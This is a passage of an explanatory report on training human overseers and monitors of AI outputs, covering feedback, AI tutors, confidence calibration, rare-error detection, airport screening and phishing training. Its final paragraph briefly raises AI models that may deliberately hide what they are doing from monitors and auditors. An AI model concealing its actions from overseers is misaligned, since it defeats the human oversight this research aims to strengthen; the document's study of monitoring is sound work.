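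It is less clear how detailed the feedback should be. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared four kinds with 400 American adults. Everyone had failed to write an equation for the fencing around a field with one side along a river. They then practised on three related problems: a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence made of two materials at different prices. After each attempt, they received one of these kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned at random:

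- Correct answer: whether their equation was right, and the correct equation.
- Generic explanation: the same information with a prewritten explanation and a diagram.
- Personalised explanation: all of the above and, after an error, two or three sentences from an AI model about that person's mistake.
- Guided questioning: a conversation with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked a series of smaller questions.

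One participant left out a whole side of a yard because it had a ten-foot gate. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate and then asked how the gate would change it. The participant removed the whole side again, so the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet. The participant then wrote the correct equation. If a participant had not found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave and explained it.

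Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) with the tutor's guidance. Everyone then took a test without feedback. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one was about the missing side from the initial question, and one combined several features.

| Feedback | Harder versions of practised problems | Missing side | Combined problem | Minutes of practice | Rated helpfulness (out of 6) |
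|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 4.18 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 4.43 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 4.77 |
| Guided questioning | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 5.03 |

People who had guided questioning scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) above the average of the two explanation groups on the harder versions of the practised problems. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the lead over generic explanations alone was about 6 points. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference on the other two questions. If overseers respond the same way, guided questioning about bad citations will help them mainly with bad citations. A later section examines why gains tend to stay so narrow.

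Personalised explanations had no detectable benefit over generic ones, and neither kind reliably beat showing only the correct answer. People rated personalised explanations as more helpful than the correct answer alone (4.77 versus 4.18 on average), even though the two groups scored 42% and 41% on the harder problems. Trainers shouldn't choose feedback just because overseers like it.

Guided questioning took nearly twice as long as the other kinds of feedback. The other groups could have done two or three more problems in the extra six minutes, but the experiment had no group that did. It also tested people immediately, so it provides no evidence about how long the benefit lasts. But people in the guided group found the session less frustrating and more interesting, which matters if they have to come back for more sessions.

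The tutor offered a chance to try again, smaller questions, personal feedback and an encouraging tone, any of which might have helped. Asher and colleagues note that some of these don't require a language model. For planted errors, trainers can write two or three guiding questions in advance. They can confirm a correct verdict and show the evidence, saving the slower questioning for misses and false alarms.

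### When an AI gives the feedback

An AI tutor has little effect if people don't use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics used the site and its tutor during their daily remedial sessions. Other grades continued with their usual sessions, which in most schools included other practice software.

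The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain expected from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without the tutor. Human tutoring typically raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. Almost all the pupils (96%) tried the tutor, Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy started opening the chat window automatically, but this did not detectably change how often pupils used the tutor. The trial can't show what the tutor would have achieved with more use.

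Optional help is likely to work even less well for overseers than for pupils. A pupil who can't solve an equation usually knows she is stuck, but a rater who has just accepted a bad citation thinks she has finished. Feedback should therefore start automatically after each wrong verdict, as it did in Asher's experiment, and require a second attempt.

AI tutors can also do too much of the learner's work. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each shown with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that had searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Afterward they judged the same headlines again, then new ones without help.

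The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But when participants judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items, so the catch rate fell while the false alarm rate hardly changed. This means participants had become worse at telling fake items from real ones, not just more reluctant to call something fake.

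It is safer to conclude that a month of conversations produced no detectable improvement in unaided judgement than that the chatbot harmed it. The study was small and had no control group that judged the same news without AI. Participants may have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session, and with only 49 items in total, some sessions may have been harder than others. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could easily be chance. The assisted results alone would have made the training look effective.

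Participants had judged each item before discussing it with the chatbot, so attempting an answer first was not enough to produce learning. The chatbot then found and interpreted the evidence for them. One participant wrote of its checks across several sources: "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process." Participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be better at detecting fakes unaided afterwards (r = 0.29). This fits Asher's results, but the evidence is weak because the researchers examined many conversational strategies and this correlation was barely significant.

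Overseers face a further risk, because their job is to question AI. Rani and colleagues excluded the news items that their chatbot had misjudged, so participants did well whenever they followed it. A rater corrected for weeks by a persuasive AI that is always right may learn to trust confident AI explanations in general. A tutor built on the model whose outputs she rates might also make that model's mistakes.

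Trainers can reduce these risks by giving the tutor a reference answer and evidence that people have checked. The tutor should direct the overseer to the source and ask her what it shows, rather than summarise it for her. Trainers should measure her progress only by verdicts she reaches without the tutor.

### When to move on

Oreopoulos, Liut and their team tested the common rule of moving on after several correct answers in a row, in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before continuing to the next part, while others could continue after attempting one. The rule increased the share of pupils who reached three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Pupils under the rule attempted 4.62 more questions on average but answered only 1.23 more correctly. The rule alone produced no clear benefit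 on a test a week later.

A random selection of pupils also got an AI tutor that guided them through their mistakes. Among pupils who had to get three in a row, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially none on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. Requiring more practice may therefore do little unless people also get good help after mistakes.

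A run of correct answers is even weaker evidence for overseers, who usually choose between flagging an output and passing it. If half the cases are faulty, a person who guesses on ten cases has a 51% chance of getting at least three in a row right. Trainers should also ignore answers that an overseer corrected with help, because these show that the guidance worked on that case, but not that she would have found the error alone.

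### A 30-minute session on unsupported citations

The imaginary rater from the first section is good at catching arithmetic slips but misses most citations that don't support their claims. She spends the first three minutes of her session studying a worked example. In it, an expert underlines the claim, opens the source, finds the relevant passage and checks whether the source concerns the same thing as the claim, reports an actual result and covers the same people.

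She then judges eight short answers, each with one citation. She has to open each source herself and give a reason for every flag. The trainers use the knowledge tracing model described earlier. They set the initial probability that she has mastered the check to 0.30, the habitual flagging rate to 0.20 and the learning rate to 0.15.

| Case | Content | Her verdict | Estimated mastery afterwards |
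|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A claim about coffee cites a study of tea | Flags it | 0.69 |
| 2 | An old source with an odd title does support the claim | Passes it | 0.76 |
| 3 | A claim that bus lanes cut journey times by 20% cites a report that only forecast this | Passes it | 0.53 |
| 4 | The source supports the claim in different words | Passes it | 0.64 |
| 5 | The citation is sound, but the answer adds up three figures wrongly | Flags the sum | 0.64 |
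| 6 | A claim about all adults cites a study that found the effect only in patients over 70 | Flags it | 0.89 |
| 7 | The source supports the claim, but only in a table near the end | Passes it | 0.92 |
| 8 | A claim that a new timetable raised school attendance cites a plan that only predicted this | Flags it | 0.98 |

Four of the eight citations are sound. In case 5 she has to look for something other than bad citations, and the trainers count it only towards her estimate for arithmetic.

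For each of the seven cases she judges correctly, the software confirms her verdict and shows the relevant passage from the source. Each takes about three minutes, including the feedback. Case 3, which she misjudges, takes six. She tells the trainers that she passed it because the report mentions both bus lanes and 20%. The software asks her to find the sentence with the figure, then asks whether the bus lanes had opened when the report came out. She realizes they had not and changes her verdict. If she had not seen the problem after a third question, the software would have shown her the answer. Case 3 is recorded as a miss either way.

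The trainers also use her miss to choose the last case. She mistook a forecast for a result in case 3, so case 8 includes another forecast, on a different subject and after four other cases. If she had caught the error in case 3, they would have used case 8 to test whether she notices a different kind of error, such as an answer that claims a cause when its source reports a correlation.

By the end, her estimate is above 0.95, but the last bad citation resembled an error she had just worked through, so the trainers let her take a retest rather than move on. A week later, she judges eight new answers without help, four with unsupported citations and four sound. The trainers use natural errors if they have them. To pass, she must catch at least three of the bad citations for the right reason and accept at least three of the sound answers.

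According to the same model, a rater who has mastered the check has an 81% chance of meeting both numerical requirements, compared with 2% for one who has not. A rater who flags everything will always fail. If the rater fails, she gets another session with new cases, starting with the kinds of bad citation she missed. If she passes, the trainers move on to her next weakest error type and include occasional bad citations in later sessions to check that she still catches them.

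## Training people to know when they may be wrong

When the imaginary rater in case 3 passed the claim about bus lanes, her verdict did not show how sure she was. If she had added that she was only 60% sure, a supervisor could have asked a colleague to check the source, whereas nobody would have checked again if she had said 95%.

An organisation might escalate only the verdicts that its overseers doubt, give confident raters more weight when several people judge the same output, and let an AI system overrule an overseer who is less sure than the system is. These rules work only if overseers are right more often when they are more confident. An overseer is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure.

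### Scoring confidence

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated confidence in a verdict and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Suppose a rater says she is 90% sure of each of ten verdicts and is right on six. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10, or 0.33. If she had said 60% each time, she would have scored 0.24. She would not have caught any more errors, because her verdicts would have been the same.

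The score also rewards honesty. If her real chance of being right is p and she states a confidence of f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

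calibration = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − ō)²

variability = ō(1 − ō)

Here n_k is the number of verdicts given with confidence f_k, o_k is the share of those that were right, and ō is the share of all N verdicts that were right. The calibration term is 0 when confidence matches accuracy at every level. Resolution is high when a person is right much more often at some levels of confidence than at others. The table adds a rater who is also right on six of ten verdicts but knows which two she can be certain of.

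| | Says 90% every time | Says 60% every time | Says 100% twice and 50% eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 and 4 of 8 |
| Calibration (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Variability | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The rater who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but her supervisor can't tell which verdicts to check. With the last rater, the supervisor can find all four mistakes by rechecking eight verdicts. Choosing which verdicts to escalate therefore depends on resolution, so training that improves only calibration will do little to help.

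As with catch rates, trainers need far more than ten verdicts to measure either calibration or resolution.

### What calibration training teaches

In the classic experiments, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants judged probabilities in 11 sessions of 200 questions and received comprehensive feedback after each session. They learned a lot, almost all of it from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

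Three to twelve months later, the same researchers tested 15 of these trainees on 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares them with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including the two authors. The trainees' calibration score was 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained people and 0.0100 for the researchers. The untrained people claimed certainty in 22% of their answers and were right in 85% of those, while the trainees claimed certainty in 10% and were right in 96% of those.

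The trainees seem to have gained a lasting skill, but the test may have overstated it. They got 67% of the questions right, the same as in their last training session, so the level of confidence they had learned happened to fit. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore also compared easy questions with hard ones. For every 10 points by which accuracy was higher on the easy questions, the trainees' confidence was only about 3 points higher, compared with almost 4 for untrained people and 6 for the researchers. The trainees had apparently learned to be less confident in general, but not which answers to doubt.

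A more recent course had the same limitation. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course combined repeated tests and feedback with techniques such as assuming that an answer is wrong and explaining why. Both times, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

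Before the course, the analysts' ranges were much too narrow. Afterwards they were wider and contained the right figure more often, a large reduction in overconfidence (d = 1.17). But on the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. There was no control group, but familiarity with the tests would not easily explain why the analysts improved on one task and got worse on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence rather than making analysts better at monitoring their own accuracy. An overseer's verdict is more like a true-or-false answer than a range, so trainers should find out whether she is overconfident before trying to make her less confident.

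The forecasting tournament is the best evidence that training can improve resolution too. It ran for two years and included 199 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before a given date. Mellers and her team randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. The most effective module took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to avoid errors such as overconfidence.

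In the first year, people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 without training and 0.36 with the module, measured in the middle two weeks of a question's life. The tournament's scale ran from 0 to 2, so these scores correspond to about 0.20 and 0.18 on the scale used above. Training improved both calibration and resolution, although Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters were still overconfident. The tournament continued for two more years with new questions and revised training, and in each of the four years, trained forecasters working alone scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. According to Kelly and Mandel's summary, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) attributed the better calibration to reduced overconfidence.

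The module taught people how to forecast as well as how sure to be, which may be why resolution improved. Overseers could be taught in a similar way. If a tenth of a model's citations fail to support their claims, a rater could start with a 10% chance that a given citation fails, then adjust that estimate after checking the source. People may need both kinds of teaching. In a direct comparison, feedback on people's confidence reduced overconfidence but did not help them discriminate, while feedback on the subject improved discrimination but made them more overconfident. If practice on error types works like feedback on the subject, overseers will catch more errors but also become too sure that they have caught them all.

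Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's research programme, concludes that warning people about overconfidence has no effect. Asking them why their preferred answer might be wrong seemed to work better, though it did not help in one of the programme's experiments. The report also says the eight researchers were no more sensitive to difficulty than other people, which contradicts the figures from 1980.

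### Calibration training for people who use AI

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied people who predicted others' income from short profiles. In the first of its three studies, people whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely were more likely to follow wrong advice from an AI (a correlation of 0.34) and to reject correct advice (0.40).

The second study tested three ways to improve calibration, without any AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned 241 people to one of these methods or to a control group:

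- Think the opposite: before stating their confidence, participants wrote down what might favour the other answer and why they might be wrong.
- Bet: they staked up to ten coins on each prediction.
- Feedback: they first made 20 extra predictions, learned after each whether they had been right and whether their confidence had fitted, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

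The feedback and think-the-opposite groups were better calibrated than the control group, but the betting group was not. All three groups predicted more accurately than the control group. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 more cases, so practice may explain their improvement. Thinking of the opposite was more tiring. The control group had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and think-the-opposite groups rated theirs. Trainers therefore can't rely on overseers to report that they need this training.

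In the third study, participants also received AI advice. Ma and colleagues found that calibration training made them less likely to reject correct advice and improved their results, but did not stop them from following wrong advice. This is discouraging for oversight, because overseers most need to avoid accepting wrong outputs. People who learn that they are less accurate than they thought have good reason to trust the AI more.

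She would also need to know how far to trust the AI's stated confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants who had help judging an AI's confidence recognised when it was underconfident, significantly more than without help. When the AI was overconfident, participants with help trusted its predictions less. Judging an AI's confidence may be easier to teach than self-knowledge, because a developer can measure a model's calibration and tell every overseer the result.

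### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that checking a wrong answer can make an overseer more sure of it. They ran two experiments with non-experts who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, stated their confidence, discussed the questions with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. When asked directly beforehand, the model had been right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

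The discussions raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers, which were 75% correct. Their confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.51 log odds when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. (The log odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)].) Someone who began at 50% confidence would therefore end at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

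Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. But it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and their Brier scores were worse (0.376 against 0.329). The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time.

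The second experiment allowed much more checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged 48 questions each. They stated their confidence before and after reading GPT-4's answer to each question, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and stated their confidence again. Half of the freelancers also received six guiding questions written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the guiding questions and 74% without them, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions on GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the truth.

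In both groups, confidence in the model's answer rose when participants read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research had some value, because participants moved less far towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But when they found nothing that contradicted the answer, many participants took that as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

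When an overseer researches an answer and finds nothing that contradicts it, the answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how good her search was. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research never contradicts a right answer. If her research would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing should raise her confidence from 75% to 94%. If it would expose only 20%, her confidence should rise to just 79%. Trainers could teach overseers to ask how likely they would have been to find an error if there were one. Practice cases with known answers would show them how often their searches miss errors of each type.

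Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Their experiment can't fully separate confirmation bias from a lack of expertise, because everyone who researched the questions saw the model's answer first. A non-expert might find misleading evidence about surgery even without seeing that answer. Experts judging easier questions might also do better.

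### Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had been more encouraging. People who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than people without one or the model alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the transcripts. On exam questions from MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, rather than exposing its errors by questioning it. The transcripts don't settle this, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

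This strategy can improve results without any real oversight. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20 of the 100, including 15 that the model gets right and five that it gets wrong. She answers those 20 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 80, of which 60 are right. Together they get 80 right, five more than the model alone. But she corrected errors only on questions where she did not need the model's answer, and she accepted its other 20 errors without checking them.

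If a better model gets 95 questions right, the same person raises the total only to 96. If the model also knows everything she knows, she catches none of its five errors. Her calibration may be perfect in both cases, because she always knows which answers she knows. Better calibration improves this strategy, but it does not help her find an error in an answer she could not have given herself.

Overseers therefore need a way to avoid endorsing what they have not checked. A form could offer "I could not verify this" as a third verdict, and ask overseers what they checked as well as how sure they are. An overseer who is 95% sure because the model is usually right adds no information about this output. Trainers should also choose practice cases where the overseer doesn't know the answer but can still find the flaw, such as a bad citation on an unfamiliar subject.

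### Measuring insight separately from skill

A person's confidence usually separates her right verdicts from her wrong ones better when she is good at the task, so resolution partly reflects skill. Meta-d′ allows for this. It is the d′ she would need for her confidence ratings to separate right from wrong verdicts as well as they do, if she based those ratings on all the information behind her verdicts. Dividing meta-d′ by her actual d′ gives the M-ratio. For a person with a d′ of 1.5, a meta-d′ of 1.2 gives a ratio of 0.8, which means her confidence reflects most of what she knows. A meta-d′ of only 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.4, which means she is a poor judge of which of her verdicts to trust.

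A high ratio doesn't guarantee good calibration. Someone who says she is 95% confident whenever she is right and 90% confident whenever she is wrong has excellent insight but is badly overconfident about her mistakes. A supervisor could still treat her 90% as a warning. If her confidence were the same for right and wrong verdicts, it wouldn't help the supervisor find her mistakes.

One proposal would apply these measures to people who judge debates between AI models. Two models would argue for opposite answers, and the judge would rate the truth of each claim and her confidence in that rating before choosing a winner. One debate would then yield enough judgements to estimate d′ and meta-d′, as well as showing whether she chose the right side. Low insight might mean that persuasive arguments were raising her confidence but not her accuracy. Under the proposal, a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of about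 0.8 would count as good and one below 0.5 as poor. The proposal is still only a design, and it needs a reference answer for every claim. Claims within a debate also depend on one another, so thirty claims from one debate provide less evidence than thirty separate cases.

### Should confident raters count for more?

In its agenda, UK AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings. In principle they should. If raters make independent mistakes, and each rater's chance of being right is p, the best weight for a vote is ln[p/(1 − p)]. A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If one 95% rater flags an output and two 70% raters pass it, a simple majority would pass it, but a weighted vote would flag it. If the output was as likely to be faulty as not before the ratings, it now has a 78% chance of being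 faulty.

Now suppose the rater is right only 70% of the time when she says 95%. The real chance that the output is faulty is then 30%, and weighting by her stated confidence has turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Raters who overstate their confidence most would have the most influence. Raters who learned that confidence brings influence would also have a reason to exaggerate, unless the organisation scored their confidence with something like the Brier score.

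Weighting ratings by confidence may not let a lone expert prevail either. In the earlier example, nine raters never opened the cited sources and a tenth always did. If each of the nine is 60% sure that a bad citation is sound, the tenth must be more than 97.5% sure that it is bad to outweigh them under this formula. If they are each 90% sure because the answer reads well, she has no chance. The second experiment by Recchia's team suggests that even raters who look things up can become surer of a wrong answer, in which case weighting by confidence would strengthen the error in the training data.

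A safer method is to replace each rater's stated confidence with her record. If she has been right on 70% of the test cases where she said she was 95% confident, her vote should count as 70%. Mellers and her team's best method of combining forecasts also gave forecasters different weights, although their result does not show how well weighting by stated confidence would have worked. Trainers should keep a separate record for each error type where there are enough cases, as with ability estimates. They can collect these records with little extra work by asking for a confidence figure with every verdict in practice and on retests, before giving any feedback.

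## Keeping monitors alert to rare errors

Half of the answers in the rater's retest were faulty, and she knew that it was a test. A monitor at work may read a hundred sound outputs before a faulty one arrives without warning. She can miss errors that she would easily catch during practice, because attention fades over a long watch and because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started.

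### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied fading attention since the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. This effect can appear within minutes, so breaks and shorter shifts, the obvious remedy for fading attention, will do little about it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to the effect in 2005 with experiments on visual search, and many studies have since varied how often the target appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise the share of targets missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

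A meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the displays contained a target with searches in which few did, usually 2% to 5%. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, raising their threshold by 1.80 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on their ability to tell targets from other items (0.13, with a 95% range from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies found larger threshold shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. Radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

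Suppose that when errors are common, a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 catches 90% of them and flags 11% of sound outputs. If rarity raises her threshold until she catches only 65% of errors, she will flag about 2% of sound outputs. Her d′ is still 2.5, so training her to recognise errors better would not address the change in her threshold. Whether the higher threshold is a mistake depends on how serious misses are compared with false alarms.

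Feedback can make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found that it was about one standard deviation larger when people were told after every display whether they had been right. When errors are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that passing an output was correct, so people learn to expect no errors. Summaries after a block of displays had no reliable effect, but that evidence all came from one publication.

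The frequency of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. Similarly, if 1% of the outputs a monitor checks are faulty and the errors fall into twenty types, she will see a typical type once in 2,000 outputs.

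*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have failed in the laboratory. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not help, and the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results. In one experiment, people who could correct their last response caught many of their mistakes, which suggests that some misses are hasty answers. An undo button is easy to add, so a monitoring interface should have one.

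### Making errors seem less rare

Wolfe's group found a remedy that worked better. Halfway through a long search for rare targets, they inserted a burst of displays, half of which contained a target, and told people after each display whether they had been right. People then missed fewer targets in the rest of the search, where they received no feedback.

Becker and colleagues compared a burst of target-rich displays with planted targets scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of which contained a target. Others got 50 extra displays at random points, all with a target and feedback. Both methods helped students find a larger share of the targets in the ordinary displays, and the gains did not differ detectably.

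In a later experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes. Planted targets raised their catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The students had apparently begun to look first at shapes resembling the most frequently planted target. In another experiment, planting targets did not improve the catch rate for a target that the researchers never planted, a problem discussed in a later section.

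The improvement looks like a gain in discrimination, but the students raised too few false alarms for the researchers to calculate d′. If false alarms had risen from 0.5% to 1%, a lower threshold alone could explain the higher catch rate. Whether discrimination improved or the threshold fell matters less for a monitor than for a course, because part of the aim is to bring the monitor's threshold back down.

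Feedback on the planted targets was useful but not essential. Students who received none still caught more of the target that was planted often, so seeing more targets seems to explain much of the improvement. Students who received feedback caught 75% of targets overall, against 68% for the rest. But the gap was about as large in the blocks without planted targets, so the two groups may have differed in motivation or ability. Still, without feedback, a monitor who misses a planted error never learns that it was there.

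### Two decades of training at airports

Airport screening is the longest-running case of adaptive training for people who look for rare targets. X-Ray Tutor, a program that Adrian Schwaninger helped to develop, shows screeners X-ray images of bags, and they decide whether each bag contains a threat. It starts with weapons and bombs that are easy to see. As a screener improves, the program rotates these items, hides them behind other objects and puts them in fuller bags. It adjusts these settings to each screener's results. Schwaninger and Wales say such training helps by finding a person's weaknesses and giving them more work there.

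In *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening*, Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) followed 72 screeners for six months. The screeners completed an average of 28 sessions of 20 minutes each. After each image, they learned immediately whether they had detected a threat, missed one or raised a false alarm. The researchers tested them four times, always on bombs they had not seen before, and rotated the tests among four groups so that differences in test difficulty would not explain any gain. Average detection sensitivity (d′) rose by 71%, and screeners also recognised bombs faster. The study had no untrained group, so experience at work may account for some of the improvement.

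At a mid-size European airport, 97 screeners trained with X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week, while 112 colleagues spent the same time on a conventional program. After six months, the first group's d′ had risen substantially, most of all for home-made bombs, and the second group's had not changed. At another airport, screeners who used a different conventional program improved slightly. Regular practice is therefore not enough by itself. It remains unclear whether adaptation made the difference, because the conventional program at the first airport also had far fewer threat images and did not show objects from many angles.

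In later records of 5,717 screeners who took yearly tests over four years, scores improved strongly with training. The amount of training varied, so keener screeners may have both trained and learned more. The tests also contained far more threats than real luggage does, so a high score does not show that a screener will notice a bomb after months of harmless bags. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007), in *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners*, reported that performance at work improved too.

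To keep screeners alert through months of harmless bags, many countries also require Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners detected threats better at airports that had adopted the system than at others, and found the work more engaging. Data from live operation are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many fictitious threats work best or how much of the improvement is due to them.

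### Why phishing training did so little

Companies use a similar idea against phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. They send staff harmless imitations and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month test of this on 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, who saw an error page after clicking.

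Trained employees' click rate on the fake emails was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a far larger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no relation between clicking and how recently an employee had taken the yearly security course.

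The trial counted only clicks, so it can't show whether trained staff also began to ignore genuine emails. Even on this favourable measure, training had a tiny effect, while the airport studies reported large gains in d′. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Employees in the four training groups received much less training than a screener in Schwaninger and Hofer's study, who practised for nine hours. The employees saw 15,332 lessons in total, or about one per person over eight months. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

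Employees also got feedback only after clicking, whereas screeners in training got it on every verdict. In any month, about nine in ten employees did not click and so received no lesson, although many of them would click on a later email. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail afterwards than those who left it unfinished, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

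Motive also differs, since looking for threats is a screener's job, while a nurse opens her email to do something else. Finally, a phisher can write a new kind of message when the old one stops working. Airport threats change as well, but a bomb still needs certain parts, and the training library can hold images of hundreds of objects from many angles.

People whose main task is monitoring AI resemble screeners in training dose and motive. An employee who approves an AI agent's actions between other duties is more like the nurse. Whether monitors face an opponent who adapts to them depends on the AI system. A model that makes honest mistakes does not change them to get past a monitor, though a new version may make different ones. UK AISI also wants auditors to prepare for models that may deliberately hide what they are doing, which would be more like phishers.

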